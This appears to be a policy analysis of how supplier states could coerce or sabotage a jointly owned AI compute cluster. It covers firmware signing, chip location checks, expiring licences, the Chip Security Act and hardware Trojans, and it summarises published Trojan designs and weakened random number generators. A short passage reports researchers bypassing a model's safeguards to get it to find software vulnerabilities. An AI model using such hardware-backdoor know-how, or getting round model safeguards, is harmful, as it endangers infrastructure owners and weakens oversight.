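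Relative size is also an incomplete measure, because the cluster could still repeat any training run it had managed before, and better algorithms would let it do more with the same chips. For a member that mainly wants AI for its hospitals and public services, 9% of a much larger frontier may be enough, but it would not be enough for members that joined to prevent one country from controlling the most powerful systems.

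### How much a stock of spares buys

Big clusters need spares even when relations with the supplier are good. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) used two and a half years of error records from the American supercomputer Delta to simulate larger systems, and found that they would need 5–20% more capacity than the work requires. Raising GPU availability to 99.9% would cut that extra capacity to a quarter of its size. Cao and colleagues kept 10% extra capacity.

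A 10% stock of spares would cover about three years of failures at 3.3% a year, or a little over one year at 9%. If nobody could repair anything and hardware failed at 5% a month, the stock would last two months. A joint project could therefore protect itself fairly cheaply against a short interruption in repairs, provided it stored small parts as well as accelerators.

The same stock would do very little to help the cluster keep up with the frontier. Replacing every failed chip for a year would leave the cluster about 3% larger than it would otherwise be, and the largest site grows by that much in ten days. To stay level with the largest site for a year, the members would have to store accelerators with 2.3 times the computing power of the cluster. They would have to buy these during a shortage and leave them idle while newer models came out, so it would be better to install them immediately.

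Software can reduce the harm from each failure. In ordinary training, all GPUs must work at once, so one fault stops the whole run. Salpekar and colleagues divided the GPUs into groups so that the others keep training while one group restarts. At about 100,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. The method would help a cut-off cluster, but it would also help the cluster's competitors.

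Stopping deliveries therefore gives a supplier little leverage if it wants a concession within a week, but much more if it can wait a year.

### What supplier states have done to their partners

One of the best-documented cases involves Intelsat, the organisation on which Forethought models its joint project. France and Germany built two communications satellites called Symphonie, which they first intended to compete with Intelsat. They had no European rocket ready to launch them, so they turned to the United States. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, the contract with NASA limited the satellites to experimental and humanitarian purposes. France and Germany accepted, and the satellites were launched from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975. Symphonie never competed with Intelsat for paying customers, which was the outcome the United States wanted.

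Europe had already decided not to depend on American rockets again. On 31 July 1973, ministers from ten countries approved developing the rocket that became Ariane. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* names the American condition as the impetus for the programme. ArianeGroup builds the rocket and may have simplified the history. Historians generally agree that American launch policy influenced the decision, but they disagree about how much. Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, more than six years after the ministers approved it. By the early 1990s it had most of the world's commercial launch market.

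The F-35 programme, Belfield's model for a joint AI project, shows what can happen to a partner that helped pay for the hardware. Turkey joined in 2002, and its companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. When Turkey bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles, the United States demanded that it give them up. Turkey refused, and in July 2019 the United States removed it from the programme and withheld the aircraft it had ordered. Turkey then put more effort into its own fighter, the KAAN, which it had begun years earlier and which first flew in February 2024 with American engines. The remaining partners moved production of the Turkish parts to other countries, so Turkey's role as a supplier gave it little protection.

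European members of the F-35 programme still have American support but would find it hard to replace. They rely on the United States for spare parts, software updates and much of the data the aircraft uses to identify enemy radars. In March 2025, after the US government briefly suspended military aid to Ukraine, politicians in several countries asked whether Washington could disable their F-35s. The American office that runs the programme said the aircraft has no kill switch. Even without one, an air force cut off from parts and updates would gradually lose the use of its aircraft. Governments drew different conclusions. Spain ruled out buying the F-35 in August 2025, while Belgium and Denmark decided that year to order more.

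Taiwan has also threatened to restrict chip exports to a country far less important to it than the United States. South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and told it to leave Pretoria, the capital. Taiwan wanted South Africa to negotiate over the office, so on 23 September 2025 it announced that exports of 47 chip-related products to South Africa would need prior approval. South Africa pointed out that it supplies platinum-group metals, which chipmakers need, but also offered talks. Taiwan suspended the measure two days after announcing it, before it had taken effect, so South Africa lost no shipments. Taiwan had obtained talks, but South Africa had not reversed the downgrade.

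The dispute over Nexperia did far more damage. Nexperia is a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, Wingtech, and makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order that let it block the company's major decisions, citing fears that technology and production would move to China. On 4 October, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged about 70% of its products. Within weeks, carmakers warned that they would have to stop production, and Honda cut its output in North America. China wanted the Dutch government to end its intervention. China began to allow exports again in November, after a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents had eased wider trade tensions. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

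China thus got its main demand in less than seven weeks, though its truce with the United States makes it hard to tell how much the export ban contributed. A Dutch court had separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, and that suspension remained in force. The company split into hostile Dutch and Chinese sides. The Dutch side stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese factory, the factory turned to Chinese wafer makers, and customers looked for other sources of finished chips.

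### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the United States cut off a product that its allies were already using. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to selected partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff.

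According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once, and because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. The government had acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could find the same ones. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the government early access to future models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

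Many Europeans took this as proof that the United States could cut them off at will. Stanciuc (2026, *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*) wrote that Europe's dependence on the United States was no longer theoretical. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called Europe a "digital colony between two AI empires" (Euronews, 2026, *America can switch off the world's AI*). By early July the EU and the United Kingdom had announced a wave of measures to support their own technology, according to Adshead (2026, *Data dive*).

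Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks the fears were overblown. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, he calls the order a hasty response to a reported security problem and says export controls were the only tool available to address it. He argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without ordering its most profitable companies to turn off their services.

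He is probably right that the order was not an attempt at blackmail. The United States made no demand of any European government, and American customers lost access as well. But foreign hospitals and ministries that used Fable 5 still lost it for more than two weeks. Reiners himself reports that the EU's most senior digital official asked Washington for guaranteed access to American chips and models and did not get it, and that US controls on frontier models have only tightened since June. Europeans had good reason to worry about relying on a service that one government could stop overnight.

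A joint cluster would be less exposed in one respect. Anthropic could withdraw its models within hours because customers reached them over the internet, whereas accelerators in Japan or Germany would keep running. But half of Forethought's cluster would be on American soil, and an order barring all foreign nationals from that half would lock out the staff of eight of the nine founders, unless the treaty and US law had already exempted them.

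### How often withholding worked

Four of these cases involve a clear demand backed by refused or restricted supply.

| Case | Demand | Did the supplier get it? | Did the buyer build its own supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symphonie, 1970s | No commercial use | Yes | Yes, Ariane |
| Turkey and the F-35, 2019 | Give up Russian missiles | No | In part, with American engines |
| Taiwan and South Africa, 2025 | Negotiate over Taiwan's office | Talks, but no reversal | No |
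| Nexperia, 2025 | Withdraw the Dutch order | Mostly | In part, by changing suppliers |

In two of the four cases, the supplier got all or most of what it wanted, and in a third it got talks. One buyer built a full replacement, and two built or found a partial one. The June 2026 order does not fit the table because it contained no demands on foreign buyers, but it also strengthened support in Europe for a home-grown alternative. Four cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and they leave out any threats that worked in private.

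Suppliers seem to take the risk of creating competitors seriously. Reiners points out that in 2025 the US government relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China because it feared a shortage would only win customers for Huawei.

New competitors take years to appear, however. Ariane took more than six years to reach its first flight, and at present growth rates, a cluster without new chips would fall below a tenth of the size of the largest site within two years. The members' own chip industry might eventually take the supplier's market, but too late to help the cluster that had been cut off.

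## What control does a chip maker keep over chips it has delivered?

The accelerators in a joint cluster would keep running if deliveries stopped, but their maker would still hold the signing key for their firmware. Researchers and legislators have also proposed adding functions that would report a chip's location and stop the chip once its licence ran out.

### How an accelerator starts

The signing key is one of a pair of related numbers. The maker builds the other, the public key, into the chip. For each version of the firmware, the maker computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. The maker then uses the signing key to turn the hash into a signature. Only the holder of the signing key can make a signature, which anyone with the public key can then check.

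When the chip powers on, it first runs code that the factory fixed in the silicon and nobody can edit afterwards. This code reads the firmware from storage, computes its hash and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the firmware loads and takes over; otherwise the chip does not start. Some products leave the check to a separate component. In one version of Nvidia's H100 accelerator, a security device on the card checks the firmware before the GPU can start, according to the Nvidia product brief quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024).

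The maker may have found a security hole in firmware it signed years ago, so the chip also keeps a counter that can only go up, often by burning tiny fuses. It runs firmware only if the signature is valid and the version number is at least as high as the counter. With the counter at 7, the owner can run version 7 or 8. Once an update raises the counter to 9, neither will start, although both signatures are still valid. According to the same brief, Nvidia can also revoke a signing key, which it might do after a theft.

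Once the firmware is running, the chip can attest to its state. Each chip has its own private key, and the maker keeps a record of the matching public key. A checker sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the hash of its firmware. The random number proves that the report is new, and a signature that matches the recorded public key shows that the report came from a genuine chip. The checker then compares the hash with the maker's list of approved firmware.

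### What the signing key allows

Each of these steps gives the maker some control, but none of them lets it simply switch off a chip that is already running.

| Step | What the maker can do | Effect on a running chip |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Issue updates or refuse them | It keeps its present firmware |
| Version counter | Retire old firmware through an update | None until someone installs the update |
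| Attestation | Vouch for the chip or decline to | It keeps computing, but others may stop trusting it |

The maker can block changes to the firmware but cannot force them on an owner who controls the machines. To get a new function onto chips that customers already own, Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to update, or that owners who do not update could lose their warranty or easy approval for future purchases. A joint cluster could try each update on a few servers first and keep its old firmware if the members disliked the new version.

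Refusing updates becomes harder over time, because security holes stay open and new software may need newer firmware. A maker can also withhold updates, and its government can order it to. In May 2019 the United States placed the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist, which barred Google from supplying apps and technical support for new Huawei phones. A temporary licence let Google keep updating phones that customers already had. Those phones still worked after the licence expired in August 2020, but Huawei's new models sold badly outside China without Google's apps.

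Attestation could give the maker more power than the table suggests, depending on how the members use it. Suppose they encrypt their AI model and release the decryption key only to chips the maker vouches for. The members would then have given the maker a kill switch, because if it withdrew its approval, the chips could not load the model after their next restart. They could avoid this by keeping their own copy of the maker's records and deciding for themselves which chips to trust.

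### Checking where a chip is

The same signed reports can show roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the distance d to the chip is therefore at most

d = 200 × t/2 = 100t km

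A chip that answers a server in Tokyo over fibre within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of it. Shanghai is about 1,750 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17.5 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make light travel faster through the fibre. Radio signals travel faster through air, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, but a reply within 10 milliseconds would still put the chip within 1,500 km of Tokyo, which rules out Shanghai.

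The method is better at ruling out a distant country than at identifying the building a chip is in. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so a chip often looks further away than it is. Using several servers in different places improves the estimate. The method depends on the chip's private key staying secret, because a smuggler who extracted the key could load it into another device near Tokyo and answer from there.

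Google's parent company, Alphabet, already uses similar technology to track its TPUs across its data centres and protect them against theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100.

In December 2025, Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres. It could also show which country the chips were in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. A year later, although no law required it, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside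 the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that they must use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. A joint cluster may not count as a neocloud, but the change shows how quickly a maker can make an optional function a condition of doing business.

The United States would learn little from location checks on a joint data centre whose address is in the treaty. The checks could show that chips had moved to another site or stopped responding, and roughly how many were switched on. The members may be more concerned that the checks require the chips to connect to a server outside the cluster. They might otherwise avoid such a connection to protect their models from theft.

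### Licences that run out

An expiring licence would give a chip maker far more control than a location check. In January 2024, reports by Aarne, Fist and Withers for CNAS and by Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed chips that stop working without a current licence, an idea called offline licensing. Petrie later designed a simple version that a maker could add to existing chips through a firmware update.

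In his design, a licence is a small file that a regulator signs. It contains the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip looks for a licence whenever it starts or uses up its allowance, and accepts one only if it passes four checks:

- The licence is for this particular chip.
- Its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
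- The allowance is a sensible figure, for example not a negative one.
- The signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.

The chip then records the licence number and counts down the allowance as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence, and it does no computing until it has one. The chip needs no internet connection, since its owner could request licences by email and load them by hand.

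Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a realistic speed for an H100, it would last 6.8 days. If the regulator stopped issuing such licences, a joint cluster without a reserve of them would shut down within a week, whereas a halt in chip deliveries would take months to do serious harm.

The members could protect themselves by stockpiling licences. Twenty-six licences would keep a chip running for almost half a year. Petrie treats stockpiling as a way of evading control, and suggests that regulators could demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. The size of the stockpile would therefore be one of the most important terms to negotiate.

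Hardware limits favour longer licences. The safest place to record used licences is the same kind of one-way memory that holds the firmware counter, and Petrie estimates that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of it. If each licence used up one of 100 bits, and the chip had to last five years, the average licence would need to run for at least 18 days. Restarts would use up the bits faster, because in Petrie's design a chip loses whatever is left on its licence when the power goes off. The whole cluster could therefore lose several days of permitted work in a power cut.

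Petrie thinks regulators should decide who gets a licence, since chip makers have a conflict of interest. The maker would still have power over the chips, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware. Whoever holds the maker's signing key could sign a new version with a different regulator's key or no licence check. Petrie also considers requiring several regulators to sign each licence, which would stop any one of them from granting licences alone but could make refusals easier. This shared control would protect the members only if it also covered firmware updates.

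Petrie estimated that a basic version would take about three months to develop and a more robust one about six. The design would be open to physical attacks, such as tampering with the wires that carry the clock signal. These may be hard to repeat on thousands of chips, but a software mistake could affect all of them. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, but then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. Petrie warns that a similar mistake could undermine licences. If the maker signs one faulty version of the firmware, owners who have not yet raised their counters past it could go on using it indefinitely.

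### Remote disabling of lithography machines

A supplier further up the chain may already be able to disable equipment it has delivered. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. ASML had reportedly assured the Dutch government that it could do so. Neither company confirmed the report. It is consistent with what TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN in 2022, that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

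If the report is right, the switch could give the Netherlands a much faster means of coercion than a ban on selling new machines. But it would be a poor way to put pressure on a joint cluster, because it would stop production for every customer that buys leading chips from TSMC, including the American companies whose government would be quickest to retaliate.

### How the Chip Security Act developed

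In May 2025, Reuters reported that US Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, was preparing a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips after sale and preventing unlicensed chips from starting. Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May, with Foster as a cosponsor. Of the two measures, the act firmly required only tracking.

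The *Chip Security Act 2025* (AGORA, 2025) would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before they are exported to any foreign country. Under the bill, exporters would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The department would also spend up to a year studying further functions, including ways to change how illegally acquired chips work, and could make these compulsory within another two years.

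The bill allowed the study to consider remote shutdown, though it did not call for it, because the study could cover functions that served "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Commerce Secretary thought appropriate. An ally in a joint cluster would have reason to worry about this, since a dispute with the United States over the cluster would be a matter of foreign policy.

China reacted before the bill had passed a committee. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone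 access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never contain kill switches, because hackers would exploit them.

The regulator published no technical evidence, and China had another motive for the accusation because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Chinese officials later discouraged purchases of the H20. But Nvidia's denial didn't settle the matter either, because its customers could not easily check it. A public debate about adding tracking to future chips had also made it easier to suspect the existing ones.

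In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, objected to the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee nevertheless approved the bill on 26 March by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

By then the bill was more flexible. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists location trackers as one possible mechanism, alongside on-site audits and formal assurances from companies. The deadline for requiring a mechanism had grown from 180 days to a year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so a smuggler could have time to hide what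 the inspectors are looking for. The criticism is sound, though Rehman claims no legal expertise.

In November 2026 Foster gave a different account of the industry's view. According to Newsroom America, he said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could implement the tracking measures. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account is still plausible, because CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and the company has since made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. The industry may still be right that nobody has tested such checks globally.

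Lawmakers had meanwhile decided to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Scott's committee the same day that he believed computers with his company's chips were being smuggled.

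House Republicans published a text of the defence bill on 8 December. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) describes the bill's limits on chip sales to China but does not mention location checks, so it does not confirm that the bill includes the Chip Security Act. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, and the licence to be verified before a chip could connect. The bill would revive the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left to a study.

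| Proposal or product | Location checks | Power to stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie's design, 2024 | Not required | Yes, when the licence runs out |
| Chip Security Act as introduced, May 2025 | Required for advanced chips sent abroad | Not required, but open to study and later rules |
| Committee version, March 2026 | One option among several | Not among the options CBO lists |
| Fleet Intelligence, since November 2026 | Required for neoclouds outside the United States | No |
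| Foster's planned bill, 2027 | Not the main aim | Yes, for chips without a licence |

### Do these controls entrench American power?

Jai Vipra, a researcher who has studied computing power for the AI Now Institute, objects that controls of this kind entrench the power of the United States. The Chip Security Act supports her point, because its location requirement covers chips sent abroad, including to allies. In the cluster that Forethought proposes, only the half outside the United States would have to carry the mechanisms. Faisal quotes Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who backs the bill, as saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

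The MATCH Act, another of the three chip bills meant for the defence bill, would extend American control over other suppliers. As Faisal describes it, companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, and partner countries would have 150 days to align their export rules. The Netherlands would lose some of its say over ASML, one of its own chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

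Supporters answer that the controls could help allies get more chips. If the United States can check that its chips have not reached China, it has less reason to restrict sales to everyone else. The original text of the Chip Security Act lists "streamlined and larger shipments" to partners among the hoped-for benefits. Petrie adds that regulators could withhold licences if an AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. A joint project might want such an emergency stop itself; Forethought's plan already gives every founder access to kill switches for the data centres.

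The case for location checks is stronger than the case against them. A joint cluster would have little need to keep its chips' location secret, and its members already depend on the maker's signing key, so a location report would add only slightly to American power. Accepting the checks would be a good trade for the other members if it persuaded Washington to approve the half of the cluster outside the United States.

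Vipra's objection is much stronger against expiring licences. Refusing a licence costs the supplier almost nothing, because the customer has already paid for the chip. The refusal takes effect within days or weeks, can target a single data centre, and can be reversed as soon as the customer gives way. With so little to lose, the supplier could credibly threaten it even in a small dispute. The other members would therefore need either a large reserve of licences or a guarantee that the United States could not, on its own, withhold licences or change the firmware that checks them.

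## What could be hidden in a chip, and has it been done?

Unlike a licence check, a hidden circuit is unknown to the members of a joint cluster, so they can't bargain over it. Researchers have published designs for such circuits since about 2008 and have built at least one into a working processor. There is much less evidence that any state has built one into chips it sells.

### Trigger and payload

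A hardware Trojan usually has a trigger, which is circuitry that responds to a particular condition, and a payload, which is circuitry that then changes what the chip does. *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) explains that a good trigger must stay inactive in every test the buyer might run, yet be easy for the attacker to set off. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) gives the example of a trigger that responds to only one of 2ⁿ possible inputs. If n is 64, a tester who tries a billion inputs a second needs up to 585 years to find the right one, while the attacker already knows it and needs one attempt.

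*TrojanLoC* (2025) sorts payloads into four types: those that change what a circuit does, leak information, stop the chip or slow it down.

An attacker has to hide the Trojan from both testing and inspection. A more elaborate trigger is less likely to go off during testing, but it takes up more circuitry, so an inspector is more likely to see it. Some Trojans have no trigger and work from the moment the chip is switched on, which makes them simpler but gives testers more chances to notice something wrong.

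### Where a Trojan can enter

*A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, identifies three stages at which someone could insert a backdoor into a chip: design, fabrication, and packaging and assembly. For a whole server, it helps to count the board and the firmware separately.

| Point of entry | What an attacker could change | Best-placed states | How the owner could remove it |
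|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Circuit code, licensed blocks, design software | United States | Replace the chip |
| Fabrication | Printing patterns, doping, wiring | Taiwan, and South Korea for memory | Replace the chip |
| Packaging | Extra or altered silicon beside the processor | Taiwan | Replace the chip |
| Board | Added parts, the server's management chip | Taiwan, and any country where assembly takes place | Replace the board |
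| Firmware | Start-up and management software | United States | Install clean firmware, which the maker must sign |

The Netherlands, Germany and Japan have far fewer opportunities to tamper with a chip. Their companies sell machines and chemicals that foundries use for every customer's chips, so it would be very hard for them to alter one particular design.

An attacker at the design stage works with readable code with named parts, whereas a foundry receives only the geometric layout of the finished design. Trippel and colleagues point out that an attacker at the foundry must work out which shapes matter, find room for the change and still deliver on time. They add that a fabrication attack is harder to defend against, because the buyer receives sealed chips and cannot thoroughly inspect every one.

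Someone other than the foundry or its government could also insert a Trojan. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that swaps one standard building block of a circuit for another. The swap could be made by a single employee with access to the design files, or by a hacker who altered the files on their way to the foundry. So if the members of a joint cluster found a Trojan in a chip made in Taiwan, they would not know whether Taiwan, a dishonest engineer or a third country such as China had put it there.

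The United States has less need than Taiwan to hide anything in silicon. An American designer that holds the key for signing updates could deliver clean chips and add a backdoor in an update years later. Taiwan does not have that key for American chips, so it would have to alter them before delivery and could not undo the changes afterwards.

### Dopant-level Trojans

Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements to silicon to control how each part of it conducts electricity, a process called doping. In 2013 a team led by Georg Becker, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, showed that changing the doping could be enough to create a Trojan. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), the extended version of that work, describes how the team changed the type of doping in parts of a few transistors so that certain circuits always gave the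 same output. The team added no transistors or wires, so all the wiring layers looked as they should.

Their main target was a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys. The generator's output is 128 bits long, so an attacker normally has to search 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The Trojan fixed most of the generator's internal values so that only n bits could vary. The team tested it with n = 32, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities. A computer that checks a billion a second could try them all in just over four seconds.

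The altered generator still passed the standard statistical tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), because its last step encrypts the internal values, and the output of good encryption looks random even when very few inputs are possible. The generator's self-test did not detect the Trojan either.

In a second example, the team altered a circuit used in encryption so that its power consumption revealed the secret key. An attacker would have to measure the power from close by to use this Trojan, so in a joint cluster it would be most useful to the host state.

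Becker and colleagues worked with layouts and simulations and did not manufacture a chip. Trippel and colleagues consider Trojans of this kind hard to control, because they only change existing circuits and leave little room for a trigger. Dorschel and colleagues later built on this idea and designed a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor, that lets an ordinary program take full control of the processor. They did this by swapping standard parts for others that look nearly the same but give the opposite output.

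### The A2 Trojan

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, manufactured their Trojan. They wanted a trigger that would respond only after a rare event had happened many times in quick succession. A digital counter could do this, but theirs needed 91 standard parts. They replaced it with a capacitor, which stores electric charge, and so needed as little as one added gate (a basic unit of logic).

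The capacitor gains a little charge each time a chosen wire in the processor switches. Ordinary software rarely switches that wire, so the charge leaks away before it builds up. A program written to trigger the backdoor switches the wire rapidly until the capacitor fills, and the payload then changes the bit that determines whether a program has full control of the machine.

The Trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. It worked on all ten chips the team tested, at six temperatures between −25°C and 100°C, and five ordinary test programs never set it off. The trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres. An H100 accelerator covers 814 square millimetres, so the same trigger would take up about one part in 64 million of its area, and the smaller transistors of a modern process would shrink it further.

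Matthew Hicks, one of the team, told Communications of the ACM that "an attack doesn't have to play by the digital rules." Designers normally check chips by simulating ones and zeros, and these simulations don't model a slowly charging capacitor.

Doing this to an accelerator would be harder. The team used the OR1200, a simple processor with a public design, and laid out the chip themselves, so they knew what each wire did. A foundry would have to work that out from the layout of a secret design with tens of billions of transistors. Yang and colleagues expect a foundry to manage it, because chipmakers already have software that turns a layout back into a circuit they can simulate.

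### What a Trojan could do to a joint cluster

An attacker could trigger A2 with only permission to run an ordinary program, which every member of a joint cluster would have. A member that supplies chips could therefore hide a trigger in one of its own jobs, whereas outside attackers would first have to break in. Taiwan would not be a founder under Forethought's plan, so it would need an accomplice, a trigger based on elapsed time, or influence over data the cluster would process. The attacker's other requirements depend on its aim.

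Stopping the cluster is the easiest attack, because the attacker needs a way to send the trigger but no way to get information out, and the payload can be crude. Becker and colleagues mention an earlier design in which a single network message gave an attacker complete control of a processor. A large training job runs on thousands of accelerators at once, so a trigger inside it would reach most of the cluster. A timer would remove the need for a message, but the supplier could not cancel the attack if relations improved. The main drawback for the supplier is that everyone would notice. The other members would examine the chips, and the supplier would probably never sell them another.

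A supplier that wanted to avoid suspicion could slow the cluster down, which also wouldn't require a channel for sending data out. If the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year, running a cluster 10% slower sets it back as much as a delay of about a month. Engineers might blame the software or the network. But buyers measure the speed of new accelerators very carefully, so the slowdown would have to start after the acceptance tests or affect only certain kinds of work.

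Corrupting the training with wrong results would be harder to control. Training can absorb many small errors, while large ones make it visibly unstable. Chips sometimes silently produce wrong results by accident, and Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 training to such faults. An attacker could hide deliberate errors among these faults, but would struggle to predict how the deliberate errors would affect the finished model.

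To copy the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, an attacker needs a way to send them out of the cluster as well as a way to access them. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A hidden channel would take 32 years to send that much data at a kilobyte per second, or 12 days at a megabyte per second, which would be much easier to notice. The processor also has no direct connection to the outside world, so the data would have to pass through network equipment that the members can monitor.

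Stealing the encryption key would be far easier, since a key may be only 32 bytes long. With a weakened random number generator like the one Becker and colleagues designed, the supplier might not have to send anything out, because it could record encrypted data travelling between the cluster's sites and guess the key afterwards. Under Forethought's plan, half of the cluster would be in the United States, so American agencies could tap one end of the cable without leaving the country. The members would be safe from this if they generated their keys on separate equipment from another source.

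Secretly favouring one member's jobs is the least plausible aim for a Trojan in silicon. A chip cannot run faster than its design allows, so the Trojan would have to slow down the other members' jobs. It would have to identify whose job the chip was running, and the other members could expose it by running the same program from different accounts. Cheating would be much easier in the scheduling software, which decides who gets which accelerators. The United States could also use its majority of votes to give itself more computing time.

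Stopping the cluster is therefore the most plausible of these aims on technical grounds. A supplier might prepare to do so as a contingency, without planning to act on it. But supplier states have a much longer public record of spying than of sabotage, so the theft of keys is also a serious possibility.

### What states have hidden in equipment before

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it. At their direction, the company sold many of its customers machines with weakened encryption, and the agencies read those customers' messages for decades. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the details in 2020, drawing on the agencies' internal histories.

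The targets included Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, so being a NATO ally of the United States did not protect a customer. Iran was suspicious enough to arrest one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and hold him for nine months, but according to the CIA's history it resumed buying the machines almost immediately.

Crypto AG's customers sent their encrypted messages by radio, and the agencies only had to listen. The machines needed no trigger and no secret channel to send data out. The weak random number generator would give a supplier of AI chips the same advantage.

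Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that NIST published as part of a standard in 2006, with help from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Anyone who knows the number d for which P = dQ can work out the generator's next internal state from a small sample of its output, and then predict all later output. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. Nobody outside the NSA knew how the agency had chosen the points.

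In 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated the agency had deliberately weakened the standard. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly building in a backdoor. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. No one has publicly proved that the NSA holds d, but few cryptographers doubt that the weakness was deliberate.

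Someone else may also have exploited the weakness. In 2015 the American company Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its network security products, which used Dual_EC_DRBG. Researchers found that an intruder had changed Juniper's Q, probably to read the traffic. A supplier that hides a backdoor in a joint cluster would run the same risk of a rival taking it over.

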